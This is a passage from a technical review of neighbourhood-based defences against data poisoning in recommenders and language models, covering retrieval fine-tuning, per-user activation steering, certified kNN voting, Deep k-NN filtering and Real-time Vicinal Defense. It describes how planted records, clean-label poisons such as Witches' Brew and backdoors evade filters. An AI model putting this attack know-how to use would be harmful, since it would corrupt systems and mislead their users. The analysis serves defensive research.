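Two concerns cast doubt on the gains. First, the system retrieves neighbours using the same text that it then has to predict. The results for the smaller GPT-2 hardly changed when Hardt and Sun used the first half of each sequence for retrieval and tested on the second half, which largely settles this concern. Second, they found that about 4% of a sample of validation texts had a nearly exact copy in the index. Such copies would make some predictions easier, but they are too few to explain a 20% improvement across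 the whole collection.

### What an independent reproduction found

Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated part of the study with 20 neighbours instead of 50. They tested whether the method improves predictions, and whether it lets a model that was not trained on a type of text predict it almost as well as one that was. They did not test the effect of neighbour order or repeat the comparisons with other methods. The table gives bits per byte after fine-tuning as a percentage of the value before, so a value above 100 means fine-tuning made the predictions worse.

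| Model | GitHub, original study | GitHub, reproduction | EuroParl, original study | EuroParl, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 36 | 51 | 59 | 68 |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 26 | 27 | 59 | 65 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 75 | 73 | 101 | 113 |

EuroParl contains European Parliament proceedings in several languages. The GitHub figure for GPT-Neo in the reproduction covers only about 80% of the test because the computing time ran out.

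The reproduction confirms the main result for both versions of GPT-2. With 20 neighbours, the larger version reached 0.53 bits per byte on GitHub, not far from the 0.42 of an unadjusted GPT-Neo, which had trained on the Pile. Zhou and colleagues attribute the differences from the original figures to using fewer neighbours. That explanation is doubtful for the 117-million-parameter model on GitHub, where the gap is 15 percentage points, because the larger GPT-2 did almost as well with 20 neighbours as with 50. Their description also does not make clear whether the index covered the whole Pile or only one of its 30 files. A smaller index would have supplied neighbours less similar to each query.

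The GPT-Neo results matter most for a recommender, whose neighbours normally come from data it has already trained on. GPT-2 had never trained on much of the Pile, so its neighbours supplied new information. GPT-Neo had trained on all of it and still improved on GitHub, but it got worse on EuroParl and slightly worse on mathematics problems, at 101% of the original value. These results suggest that training again on familiar data can help or harm, and that GPT-2's large gains are a poor predictor of how a recommender would do.

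The GPT-Neo results also weaken Hardt and Sun's suggestion that the method may particularly benefit groups with little data. Hardt and Sun point out that small parts of the Pile, such as the Enron emails and EuroParl, improved more than large ones. But if EuroParl's size were the reason, GPT-Neo should have benefited too. A more likely explanation is that GPT-2 was unfamiliar with the text.

Zhou and colleagues added one newer model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 trained for reasoning. On mathematics problems, its bits per byte fell to 78% of the original value. Its developers have not disclosed its training data, so it is unclear whether to group it with GPT-2 or GPT-Neo.

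Training on each query's neighbours is slow for language models. On an older graphics card, the smallest GPT-2 took about 13 seconds for each Wikipedia test sequence and 12 minutes for each book. At 13 seconds per person, a single card would need 150 days to serve a million people once. Fine-tuning a small matrix factorisation model would take much less compute, but the service would have to repeat it whenever it refreshed a user's recommendations.

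Neither study planted false text in the index, so both measured prediction quality rather than resistance to poisoning. An average over thousands of texts would also barely change if an attacker steered the model on a few chosen queries. Hardt and Sun leave poisoning to future work, proposing that fine-tuning on neighbours from a trusted source might counteract what a model learned from bad data. In a shop or streaming service, however, the neighbours come from the same records as the poison, and an attacker can plant some of them for the system to retrieve.

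### Learning from one user at a time

Training on a neighbourhood still lets other people's records influence a user's results. A stricter separation is to learn each user's preferences only from that user. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for chatbots without changing the model's weights.

Their method uses conversations in which a user reacts to an answer, for example by asking for something shorter or for a missing step in a derivation. For each conversation s, the program records the model's internal activations during its first reply, h_{s,0}, and during a reply after the user's feedback, h_{s,1}. It averages the differences over the user's S conversations:

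$$v_u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\,(h_{s,1} - h_{s,0})$$

Much of the difference in a single conversation comes from its topic. Wang and colleagues assume that these topic effects largely cancel in the average, while anything the user repeatedly asks for remains. When the user asks a new question, the program adds αv_u to the activations at one layer of the model, where α sets the strength.

A fake user's feedback therefore changes only the answers that the fake user gets. In the vote-poisoning experiments by Hillel and colleagues, planted votes affected everyone because the provider trained one set of weights on them. UPSHIFT prevents this as long as the provider doesn't also use the feedback for ordinary training. It doesn't protect against poison already in the weights. Someone with access to a real user's account could also alter that user's vector. One false conversation among 60 has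 a sixtieth of the weight in the average, but among three it has a third, and the method sets no limit on how large a single difference can be.

Wang and colleagues tested personalisation, not security. On PrefEval, a benchmark in which the model must remember a preference through a long stretch of unrelated dialogue, steering raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 78.4% to 83.6% on multiple-choice questions and from 68.8% to 76.4% on written answers. A slightly stronger setting did a little worse on both.

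In the main test, a language model played 40 users, using details from real LinkedIn profiles. Each user held 60 conversations with the chatbot, and the program computed a vector from them. Another language model, which could see the user's profile, then compared steered and unsteered answers on ten new topics. Wang and colleagues converted its choices into Elo ratings. The best setting raised the rating from 1364 to 1605 for Qwen3-8B, which corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons with the unsteered model. The gain was similar for the larger Qwen3-32B. Wang and colleagues list tests of whether steering preserves the model's general abilities among their contributions, but they report no results.

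They also checked whether the vectors were specific to each user. For five of the simulated users, a user's own vector scored only 32 to 72 points higher than other users' vectors on Qwen3-8B, and 37 to 105 points higher on Qwen3-32B. Reversing a user's vector made a much bigger difference, about 240 and 280 points respectively at the best setting. If these ratings are comparable with those in the main test, more than half of the improvement would have appeared with another user's vector. The method may therefore mostly learn a general change that most of the simulated users liked, such as answering the way the chatbot does after feedback. A provider could get that part without collecting anyone's history.

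The separation also has a drawback that neighbourhood methods avoid. A new user has no conversations from which to compute a vector, and UPSHIFT cannot use data from people with similar preferences, which recommenders rely on heavily.

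## Neighbour votes and neighbour filters against bad examples

The simplest way to use a neighbourhood is with a k-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN), which gives the query the most common label among its neighbours. It has no weights to train. One extreme record can change a model a lot when the model is fine-tuned on neighbours, but in a kNN vote it counts once, like any other record.

Voting is robust to scattered label errors. Suppose there are two labels, the same one is right for every record near the query, and annotators have flipped 20% of the labels at random. A single nearest neighbour is then wrong 20% of the time. A majority vote of 11 neighbours is wrong only if at least six of them have flipped labels, which happens 1.2% of the time.

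Planted records are different because the attacker chooses where to put them. Good records have to be the majority near the query, whatever their share of the whole dataset. Six false records are only 0.006% of a dataset of 100,000, but they decide the answer if they are among the 11 records nearest to the query. A dataset that is 30% false can still give the right answer wherever the false records are rare.

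### A guarantee from counting votes

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, turned this vote count into a certificate, which is a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a prediction. Let s_a be the number of votes for the winning label and s_b the number for the runner-up. At worst, one poisoned example takes a vote from the winner and gives one to the runner-up. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as the number of poisoned examples, e, satisfies

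$$e \le \left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b + t}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

Here t is 1 if the winner would also win a tie, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose k = 11 and the vote is 9 to 2. A fake record inserted next to the query joins the neighbourhood and pushes out its farthest member. If that member was one of the nine, the vote becomes 8 to 3. After three such insertions the vote is 6 to 5 and the prediction is unchanged, but a fourth can make it 5 to 6. The formula also gives 3 as the number of insertions the prediction can withstand.

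This is the worst case. If the two dissenting records are the farthest members, the first two insertions only replace them, and the attacker needs six insertions. An attacker who can alter existing records needs to relabel only four of the nine in any case.

Jia and colleagues prove the same bound for radius nearest neighbours (rNN), where every training example within a distance r of the query has a vote. Inserted examples don't displace existing ones, so a 9 to 2 vote is still 9 to 8 after six insertions. The theorem certifies the prediction against only three changes because it also allows for altered records. Attackers of recommenders can usually create accounts but not edit other people's, so rNN would protect against them better than the certificate suggests. But a query in a sparse region may have few neighbours or none.

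rNN can also certify several queries together. Suppose two images have different predicted labels, each with a lead of five votes, and the attacker can alter three records. The three new records could count against both images, which cuts each lead to two. To change both predictions, the attacker must then remove two supporters of each label, four in all, but can remove only three. At least one prediction survives, although the formula certifies neither image separately. This doesn't work for kNN, because an inserted record can also push out supporters of both labels.

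The certificate is useful even if the data may already be poisoned. If the vote is 9 to 2 and at most three records are false, the clean data would have given the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, because the theorem only guarantees that the false records did not change it.

Jia and colleagues treat k as fixed, but in practice people often choose it by testing several values on the same data, and poison can affect that choice. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) therefore checks every candidate value. Its quick test is meant to rule out that n poisoned records decided a vote. It takes the k + n nearest examples, deletes up to n votes for the winning label, and passes if that label still wins. With k = 3 and n = 2, five neighbours that all agree pass, because three votes remain. With k = 1 and n = 2, the test fails if the nearest neighbour has one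 label and the next two share another, because deleting the nearest neighbour's vote leaves only votes for the other label.

The proof also needs fixed distances, which is a more serious limitation for recommenders. Jia and colleagues computed image features with a fixed formula that no training example can influence. A recommender learns its embeddings from the interaction data, so one fake record can shift many users' embeddings at once and change their neighbours, which the certificate does not cover.

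### The price in accuracy

Certifying a prediction against many poisoned examples requires many neighbours. With k = 11, even a unanimous vote tolerates only five poisoned examples, and tolerating 1,000 requires a lead of about 2,000 votes. Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so a neighbourhood the size of a whole class is no longer very local.

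They compared kNN and rNN with two methods in which networks vote instead of neighbours. Bagging trains many networks on random samples of the data, and Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) splits the data into separate parts and trains one network on each. One altered example can corrupt two voters in DPA and more in bagging, but only one in kNN or rNN.

The measure was certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the method provably gives the right answer whatever the attacker does. With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST, rNN's certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than DPA's, apparently in percentage points. Joint certification contributed 15.1 points, so rNN would lead bagging by about 8 without it. On CIFAR-10, both neighbour methods also beat bagging and DPA. Replacing the fixed-formula features with those of CLIP, a network trained on 400 million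 captioned images, raised kNN's certified accuracy by 43.0% with 500 poisoned examples, assuming that nobody had poisoned CLIP itself.

Larger values of k or r lower accuracy on unpoisoned data, while smaller ones make certified accuracy fall faster as poisons increase. To make the comparison fair, Jia and colleagues tuned the other methods to about the same accuracy on unpoisoned data as kNN. For DPA, which trains one network on each part of the data, this meant splitting MNIST into 2,500 parts of 24 images and CIFAR-10 into 500 parts of 100 images. Networks trained on so few images are weak, which suggests that the shared accuracy was low, especially on CIFAR-10.

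Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, confirmed that the neighbour methods tolerate many more poisons than DPA on CIFAR-10 when low clean accuracy is acceptable. When they replaced DPA's networks with radius-neighbour classifiers that used the same image features as Jia and colleagues, DPA became about as robust as kNN and rNN. The neighbour methods' advantage therefore seems to come mostly from features that let a classifier do well with few training examples.

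Their conjecture generalises this. If the best learner needs n clean examples to get a query right, then no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisons in a dataset of N, up to a constant factor. They prove it for several simple problems. In one, there are m equally common inputs, and the label of one gives no information about the labels of the others. A learner needs on the order of m examples before it is likely to have seen the query's input, and the attacker only has to corrupt the roughly N/m records of that input. By the same reasoning, any method would struggle to protect users with unusual tastes, because few honest records are informative about them.

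### Stronger certificates since 2020

Later work has mainly improved votes among networks. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round to the vote. Suppose seven networks cast three votes for cat, two for dog, one for frog and one for horse. Corrupting one cat voter could make dog the winner. In a run-off between cat and dog, the frog and horse networks also have to choose one of the two. If both prefer cat, cat wins 5 to 2, and reversing that result takes two corrupted networks. The certificate also has to allow for attacks that change which classes reach the run-off.

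The table compares the certified accuracy (%) of Finite Aggregation, the best earlier method, with that of the run-off applied to a version of DPA that trains several networks on each part.

| Data | Poisons | Finite Aggregation | DPA with several networks per part and run-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 parts | 100 | 92.75 | 92.70 |
| MNIST, 1,200 parts | 300 | 78.91 | 81.75 |
| MNIST, 1,200 parts | 500 | 31.97 | 44.81 |
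| CIFAR-10, 50 parts | 5 | 61.31 | 65.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 parts | 10 | 50.31 | 61.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 parts | 20 | 19.93 | 47.61 |

The CIFAR-10 results in the last column required 32 networks for each of the 50 parts, or 1,600 in all. Rezaei and colleagues count an altered example as two poisons, a deletion and an insertion, whereas Jia and colleagues count it as one. Rezaei and colleagues did not test against kNN or rNN, and a vote among 1,200 parts cannot withstand much more than 600 poisons, so their MNIST results are little evidence of how networks would perform against the 1,000 poisons in the earlier test. Certificates for networks have clearly become stronger, but it is unclear whether they beat neighbour votes when there are very many poisons and low accuracy is acceptable. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) continues this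 research.

### Deleting examples that disagree with their neighbours

Neighbour votes can also filter the training data before training starts. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) designed such a filter in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* for poisons whose embeddings lie close to a victim's. For example, if the poisons are frog pictures and the victim is an airplane, the poisons' neighbours are mostly airplanes, so the mismatched label "frog" identifies the poisons.

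For each training image, the filter finds the k other training images whose values in the network's second-to-last layer are closest to that image's values. If the most common label among these neighbours differs from the image's own label, the filter deletes the image. The network then trains on the remaining images.

Peri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 against Poison Frogs, with 16 sets of 50 poisons, and Convex Polytope, with 102 sets of five. They included only attacks that worked against an undefended network. They also tested other defences, including deleting the images farthest from the centre of their class and deleting images at random.

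| Attack | Defence | Poisons removed | Clean images removed (%) | Attacks stopped (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | Deep k-NN, k = 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6 | 100 | 74.6 |
| Poison Frogs | Far from class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0 | 50 | 74.6 |
| Poison Frogs | Random deletion | 84 of 800 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 74.5 |
| Convex Polytope | Deep k-NN, k = 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3 | 100 | 93.9 |
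| Convex Polytope | Far from class centre | 509 of 510 | 9.1 | 99.0 | 93.4 |
| Convex Polytope | Random deletion | 47 of 510 | 10.0 | 33.2 | 91.3 |

The filter was close to perfect against these attacks. The loss of clean images was small but not trivial. In the Convex Polytope tests, the network was fine-tuned on only 500 images, so a 4.3% loss meant deleting about 21 clean images to catch five poisons. That attack was also fragile, since random deletion stopped a third of the attempts while removing only 9% of the poisons.

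The choice of k depends on the number of poisons. If five poisons sit together, each has the other four nearby. With k = 5, they win the vote by 4 to 1 and stay in the data. With k = 10, they lose by 4 to 6. In the tests, the defence's success rate approached its maximum at k = 10, and no attack succeeded once k exceeded 50, the number of images per class. If k is too large, the filter deletes good images. An ordinary frog picture has only 49 other frogs in its class, so a neighbourhood of 100 could contain all 49 of them and 50 pictures from the next closest class. Accuracy fell slightly when k was more than twice the class size and sharply when it was more than four times. Peri and colleagues recommend a value between one and two times the class size, which doesn't require the defender to know the number of poisons.

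The filter did worse when the victim's class had less than about 70% as many images as the others, because there were too few clean neighbours to outvote the poisons. Copying the images of the smaller class until the classes were equal restored nearly perfect protection. This works because the poisons are labelled as a different class, so they aren't copied. In a promotion attack, however, the fake records belong to the unpopular target item, so copying that item's records would copy the fakes too.

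### Poisons that do not need to be near the victim

Peri and colleagues warn that their filter may be less effective if poisons do not cluster around the victim. Witches' Brew, the attack that Borgnia and colleagues used to test mixup, does not need such clusters. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) explain in *Witches' Brew* that the earlier attacks suited networks whose embeddings hardly change during fine-tuning, and become much weaker when a network is trained from scratch. Their attack avoids this weakness by imitating the effect of a training step on the victim, rather than the victim's embedding.

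Two examples can produce similar training steps without being close together. In a linear model with squared loss, the training step on a point x is parallel to x. Training on a poison at (3, 3) therefore moves the weights along the same line as training on a victim at (1, 1), even though the points are far apart. A neighbour filter does not delete the poison if the poison's neighbours share its label.

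Geiping and colleagues report that strong differential privacy was the only existing defence that even partly weakened their attack. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) tested Deep k-NN and found that it missed most of the poisons while removing many harmless images. An attacker who knows about a filter can also design poisons to evade it. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) notes that adaptive attacks can give poisons the same internal activations as clean data, and *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) argues more broadly that many defences fail against attacks they were not built for.

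The original tests also favoured the filter, because its embeddings came from networks trained only on clean data. Someone training from scratch on data of uncertain origin has no such network, and poison may already have distorted the embeddings the filter uses to find neighbours.

### Cleaning up ordinary label errors

Neighbour filters are much older than clean-label poisoning. Jia and colleagues cite a 1972 proposal by Wilson to delete any training example whose label differs from the majority label among its three nearest neighbours. In 2020, Bahri, Jiang and Gupta applied the idea to deep learning. They train a preliminary network on the data, then look for neighbours in one of its intermediate layers, where similar images should be closer together than they are as raw pixels.

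Wilson's rule suits random errors. Suppose every example in a region should have the same one of two labels, and annotators have flipped 20% of the labels at random. The rule deletes a correctly labelled example if at least two of its three neighbours are mislabelled, which happens with probability 10.4%. A mislabelled example survives with the same probability, so filtering reduces the share of wrong labels from 20% to 2.8%. With 11 neighbours the share falls to 0.3%, and the filter deletes only 1.2% of the correct examples. If 40% of the labels are flipped, filtering with three neighbours reduces the share only to 27%.

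If errors favour one label, the filter can increase the share of wrong labels. For example, if annotators label 60% of the wolves in some group of pictures "dog", the correct labels are in the minority there, and the filter deletes most of them. Researchers have since studied kNN under such uneven errors. SelectMix, a newer related method, uses model predictions instead of neighbours' votes.

Interaction data are harder to filter than images because an unusual record is not necessarily a mistake. A filter that deletes whatever similar users did not choose would remove accidental clicks, but also records of genuine minority tastes.

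### Reranking by agreement between similar users' lists

Mo, Chen and colleagues apply the idea to a recommender's output in *Robust Recommendation against Shilling Attacks via List Consistency and Counterfactual Neighbor Analysis* (2026). They assume that users with similar tastes should get similar recommendations. If an item is in one user's list but in few similar users' lists, their proposed method, ConsisRec, should move it down.

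ConsisRec takes 40 items per user from an existing recommender and links each user to those items. It then learns new embeddings by passing information along the links, so that users with overlapping lists end up close together. Finally, it reranks the 40 items and keeps the top 20.

It also tries to reduce the influence of suspicious users and items. Three times over, it hides a random 30% of the links and measures how far each embedding moves. The assumption is that genuine users stay relatively stable. A running average of these movements gives a risk score r, which sets a node's influence on its neighbours:

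$$\gamma = \max\big(0,\; 1 - s(\beta r)\big)$$

Here s is the S-shaped function from the BPR loss and β is 0.7. Mo and colleagues describe γ as running from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning full trust, but the risk score r is never negative, so γ cannot exceed 0.5. A risk score of 1 gives a γ of 0.33, so the node has about two thirds of the influence of a node with no risk.

The only test so far used MovieLens 1M and LightGCN. Mo and colleagues added one fake user for every 100 real ones. The fake users promoted five unpopular films and otherwise chose films at random. Recall, the share of users' held-back films that appear in the top 20, was 0.2563 without the attack and 0.2545 with it. ConsisRec raised recall on the attacked data to 0.2617, which is 2.1% above the 0.2563 measured without the attack.

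Mo and colleagues conclude that ConsisRec suppresses the injected recommendations, but they did not measure how often the target films appeared in users' lists and left that to future work. The attack had hardly changed recall, so the gain in recall mostly reflects better ordinary recommendations. They also did not run ConsisRec on unattacked data, which would have shown how much of the gain was unrelated to the attack.

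The method also depends on a local majority. If a target film appears in the lists of three out of 50 similar users, the other 47 lists count against it. If the attack has already put the film in 30 of the 50 lists, the agreement between them counts in its favour, and reranking could move it up.

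## How Real-time Vicinal Defense works and what it guarantees

Xu and colleagues designed RVD for attacks that leave none of the suspicious signs that filters and rerankers need. It uses a brief round of fine-tuning for each user, without deleting any users or trying to identify fake ones.

### Fake users among the real ones

The idea came from two plots. Xu and colleagues poisoned MovieLens 1M with two attacks, PGA and MixInf, and trained AutoRec, a neural network that compresses each user's ratings into a short vector. They plotted these vectors with t-SNE, which draws each vector as a point on a flat map. In both plots, many of the fake users' points lay among those of real users. This is to be expected for MixInf, because it creates each fake history by blending two rating histories.

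Xu and colleagues conclude that a detector could not catch most fake users without also removing real ones. They blame the sparsity of the data. Since each user rates few items, there are large empty areas between the embeddings, where the model's predictions are unreliable and attackers can exploit them. They consider it impractical to fill these gaps with artificial users, because there is too much space to cover and the model would have to be flexible enough to fit it all. As a compromise, they make the model reliable only around the user it is serving, since a small neighbourhood is much easier to fit than the whole space.

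The argument also holds only if most of the neighbours are honest. Xu and colleagues reason that because fake users are rare overall, they must be even rarer among a user's neighbours, but the plots don't support this. If fakes are spread evenly among real users, their expected share of a neighbourhood is the same as their share of the dataset.

In an appendix, however, Xu and colleagues suggest that RVD does well on MovieLens 100K, a smaller collection, because the data's sparsity leaves the fakes far from the real users. MovieLens 100K is actually the densest of their four datasets, with ratings in 6.3% of its cells. Fakes may be far from real users in some datasets and close to them in others, but either possibility weakens the case for RVD. If the fakes are far away, they will rarely be neighbours, but a simple distance filter could remove them. If they are close to real users, they will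 escape the filter but also turn up in neighbourhoods.

### The procedure for one user

RVD works as follows:

1. Train the recommender on the whole dataset, including any fake users.
2. Save the parameters.
3. For the user u who needs recommendations, compute the distance from u's embedding to every user's embedding, $d_{iu} = \|z_i - z_u\|_2$.
4. Select the k users with the smallest distances.
5. Train the recommender further on the data of those k users.
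6. Score all the items for u with the adjusted model.
7. Restore the saved parameters before serving the next user.

The published algorithm does not exclude u from the search. Since u is at distance zero from itself, the user's own history is normally part of the neighbourhood, which leaves k − 1 places for other users. If u is a real user, including that history guarantees at least some honest data.

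The distances are less reliable because they come from a model that the attacker may already have poisoned, and RVD has no clean model to check them against. False ratings can shift the embeddings of both real and fake users, so an attack can influence which users the defence relies on.

Because RVD restores the original parameters after serving each user, the saved model remains poisoned and RVD has to counteract the attack again each time. To reduce the server's workload, Xu and colleagues suggest sending small models and the neighbours' ratings to the user's own device for fine-tuning. That would reveal other users' histories, and an attacker could use a fake account to see the ratings of neighbouring real users.

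### How fine-tuning can lower a target item's score

The effect on a target item depends on how the recommender treats items that a user has not rated. Suppose a matrix factorisation model has a poisoned vector of (4, 3) for the target item. It then predicts a rating of 5 for a real user at (0.8, 0.6), none of whose neighbours has rated the item.

If training uses only known ratings, as in the squared loss that Xu and colleagues give for matrix factorisation, none of the neighbours' records involves the target item. Its vector stays at (4, 3), apart from any shrinkage from regularisation. The item can still drop in the ranking if fine-tuning raises other items' scores or changes the user's embedding, but nothing in the data directly contradicts the fake ratings.

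If training counts an unrated item as a zero, every neighbour who has not rated the target item provides evidence against it. With a step size of 0.1 and the users' embeddings held fixed, one update from a neighbour with the same embedding as the user moves the item's vector to (3.6, 2.7). The predicted rating falls to 4.5, and after ten such updates it is 1.7. But the same process also lowers the predicted ratings of every other item the neighbours have not rated, including some the user would have liked. Xu and colleagues do not examine which of these effects produces their results.

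### The first theorem and its proof

Xu and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as unlearning, which normally means removing the influence of particular records from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Their first theorem is meant to guarantee that the unlearning works.

Let D₀ be the full dataset of n entries, and D₁ the k entries that remain after deleting the rest. The model trains on D₀ for T steps of gradient descent and then on D₁ for I steps, ending with the parameters θ̂. If θ* is the best possible choice of parameters for D₁, the printed theorem is

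$$|f_{D_1}(\hat\theta) - f_{D_1}(\theta^*)| = O\left(\frac{L^2\gamma^{2I}}{m^2 M}\,\log^2\frac{n}{k}\right)$$

The O means that the gap is at most a constant multiple of the expression in brackets.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f with subscript D₁ | The loss on the k remaining entries |
| L | The fastest rate at which the loss can change as the parameters change (the Lipschitz constant) |
| m | The smallest curvature of the loss in any direction; if m is above zero, the loss is "strongly convex" and has a single lowest point |
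| M | The largest curvature of the loss in any direction |
| γ | (M − m)/(M + m), the factor by which each training step shrinks the distance to the lowest point (in earlier formulas, γ was the step size) |
| η | The step size, 2/(M + m) |
| D | The diameter of the set of allowed parameters |

The diameter D appears only in a condition on the length of the first training, T ≥ I − log_γ(Dmn/2L).

The proof starts with the effect of deleting one entry. If there are j entries, deleting one moves the lowest point of the loss by at most 2L/(mj). Deleting n − k entries one after another therefore moves it by at most

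$$\frac{2L}{m}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{k+1}\right) \approx \frac{2L}{m}\log\frac{n}{k}$$

This limits the distance between the best parameters for the full dataset and the best parameters for the neighbours. The condition on T ensures that the first training ends very close to the best parameters for the full dataset. Each fine-tuning step then multiplies the distance to the best parameters for the neighbours by at most γ, so after I steps that distance is at most about (2Lγ^I/m) log(n/k).

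The last step converts this distance into a difference in loss. At a distance r from its lowest point, a loss with curvature of at most M is no more than Mr²/2 above its minimum. Substituting the distance gives

$$\frac{2ML^2\gamma^{2I}}{m^2}\log^2\frac{n}{k}$$

The printed formula is wrong because M belongs in the numerator. Doubling the loss function doubles L, m and M, and must also double the gap, but the printed expression halves. Moving M to the numerator makes the expression double as required.

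The mistake does not affect the main result, which is that the bound shrinks by a factor of γ² with every fine-tuning step. The rate depends on the ratio of M to m. If M is 10 times m, γ is 0.82, and ten steps reduce the bound to 1.8% of its initial value. If M is 1,000 times m, ten steps reduce it only to 96%. Xu and colleagues name k as the only new setting and give no values for I, m or M, so the theorem gives no figure for any of their experiments.

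### Why the theorem does not protect against fake neighbours

The earlier line-fitting example shows what the theorem guarantees. In that example, a false point at (3, −3) lowered the slope fitted to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) from 1 to 0.22. The squared loss at each point has curvature 2x², so m = 2, M = 18, the step size is 0.1 and γ is 0.8. The theorem's assumptions hold as long as the slope stays within a fixed range.

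For a query at x = 1, the two nearest points are correct. Each step of fine-tuning halves the error, and after five steps the slope is 0.98. For a query at x = 3, one of the two nearest points is false, and the slope that fits both best is 0. After five steps the slope is −0.07. The theorem holds in both cases because fine-tuning approaches the best fit to the neighbours, but in the second case that fit is wrong.

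The theorem doesn't involve distances between users, so it would still hold if the k entries belonged to random or fake users. Its bound is also smallest when k = n, because log(n/k) is then zero, but in that case the fine-tuning is just more training on the poisoned dataset.

Xu and colleagues take the theorem to mean that a larger k makes the malicious influence easier to unlearn, although they add that a large neighbourhood may not filter out enough fakes. With 6,000 users, raising k from 12 to 600 reduces log²(n/k) from 38.6 to 5.3. But this is because the larger neighbourhood has more in common with the original dataset, so its best parameters are closer to the poisoned model's and there is less to unlearn.

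Under the theorem's assumptions, the old influence of everyone outside the neighbourhood fades, including that of honest users. If training uses only known ratings and penalises large vectors, the best vector for an item that none of the neighbours has rated is zero. Complete fine-tuning would therefore remove the target item's advantage, but also everything the model had learned about thousands of other items the neighbours haven't rated. In practice, fine-tuning has to stop before that point, and the theorem gives no guidance on when.

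### What unlearning research adds

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) had already used the same argument for a different purpose. It has the same limit on the effect of a deletion, the same shrinking of the distance at each step, the same step size and the same condition on the first training. It also has M in the numerator. Xu and colleagues do not cite it, and they credit the two main parts of their proof to a 2005 work by Popkov.

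In *Descent-to-Delete*, the operator knows which records to remove, for example because a customer asked to have them deleted. Neel and colleagues assume that the dataset never falls below half its original size, and they add Gaussian noise to the parameters so that the result is statistically indistinguishable from that of training without the deleted records. RVD has no list of fake users, discards nearly the whole dataset and adds no noise. Its theorem therefore guarantees only that fine-tuning converges on the neighbours' data, which is weaker than a guarantee of unlearning.

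*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) found that several practical unlearning methods did not remove the effects of poisoning from large neural networks, and concluded that such methods currently offer little benefit over retraining. The paper did not test RVD, but its results are a reason not to assume that a guarantee for simple losses extends to deep models.

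*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) cites a finding that even a model retrained from scratch relearns a backdoor if some unidentified poison remains in the data. In RVD, the neighbours are the remaining data, so the model can relearn the attacker's preference from a fake user among them.

### Recommenders that break the assumptions

Xu and colleagues justify their curvature assumption by saying that designers usually choose a convex loss to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum. A loss is convex if, halfway between any two settings of the parameters, it is never higher than the average of the losses at those settings. The loss in matrix factorisation is not convex, even with one user and one item, each described by a single number, p and q, whose product is the predicted rating. If the true rating is 1, then p = q = 1 and p = q = −1 both predict it exactly and have a loss of 0. Halfway between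 them, p = q = 0 predicts 0 and has a loss of 1.

The squared error is convex in the prediction, which may be the source of the confusion, but it is not convex in the parameters, because the prediction is a product of them. Neural networks such as AutoRec also multiply parameters across layers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the problem for LTSMF, a variant of matrix factorisation that ignores the worst-fitting ratings. They write that this trimming affects convexity and makes unlearning harder, although the loss was not convex before the trimming either.

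Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption slightly. The loss f must still be convex but no longer has to be strongly convex, so it may have flat stretches. To restore the missing curvature, the model trains on f plus a penalty, (m/2)‖θ‖², where m is now a number that the designer chooses. With γ = M/(M + 2m) and a step size of 2/(M + 2m), the printed bound is

$$O\left(\frac{(L+mD)^2\gamma^{2I}}{m^2(M+m)}\log^2\frac{n}{k} + mD^2\right)$$

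Here too, the factor M + m should be in the numerator. The new term mD² arises because the penalty pulls the parameters away from the best fit to the neighbours, and further fine-tuning does not reduce it. A smaller m shrinks this term but makes old influence fade more slowly. With M = 10, ten steps reduce γ^(2I) to 2.6% when m = 1, but only to 67% when m = 0.1.

Theorem 2 requires f itself to be convex, so it does not cover matrix factorisation. A stronger penalty would not help. In the one-number example, the penalised loss is convex only if m is at least 2, and the best prediction is then 0 instead of 1. The published algorithm trains the whole model, but the theory could apply to a restricted version of RVD that keeps the users' embeddings fixed in both rounds of training and adjusts only the items' embeddings. The squared loss with a penalty is strongly convex in that case.

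### Local training under a vicinal name

Despite its name, RVD is a form of local training, not VRM as Chapelle and colleagues defined it in 2000. It uses existing users' data instead of artificial points, and it adjusts the model separately for each user. The most similar method is Hardt and Sun's for language models, also from 2023. Both methods fine-tune a model already trained on all the data, so some of the poisoned data's effect can remain even when all the neighbours are honest.

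One could try to fit RVD into the VRM formula by treating user u's neighbourhood N_k(u) as a vicinity, with a weight of 1/k on each neighbour. If ℓ_j is the loss on user j's data, the average over all users is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(u)}\ell_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{c_j}{k}\,\ell_j(\theta)$$

where c_j is the number of neighbourhoods that include user j. Fitting one model to this average, as VRM does, would be ordinary training with unequal weights. A fake user who appeared in many neighbourhoods would have more influence than before. RVD can leave a fake user out of someone's fine-tuning only because it adjusts the model separately for each person.

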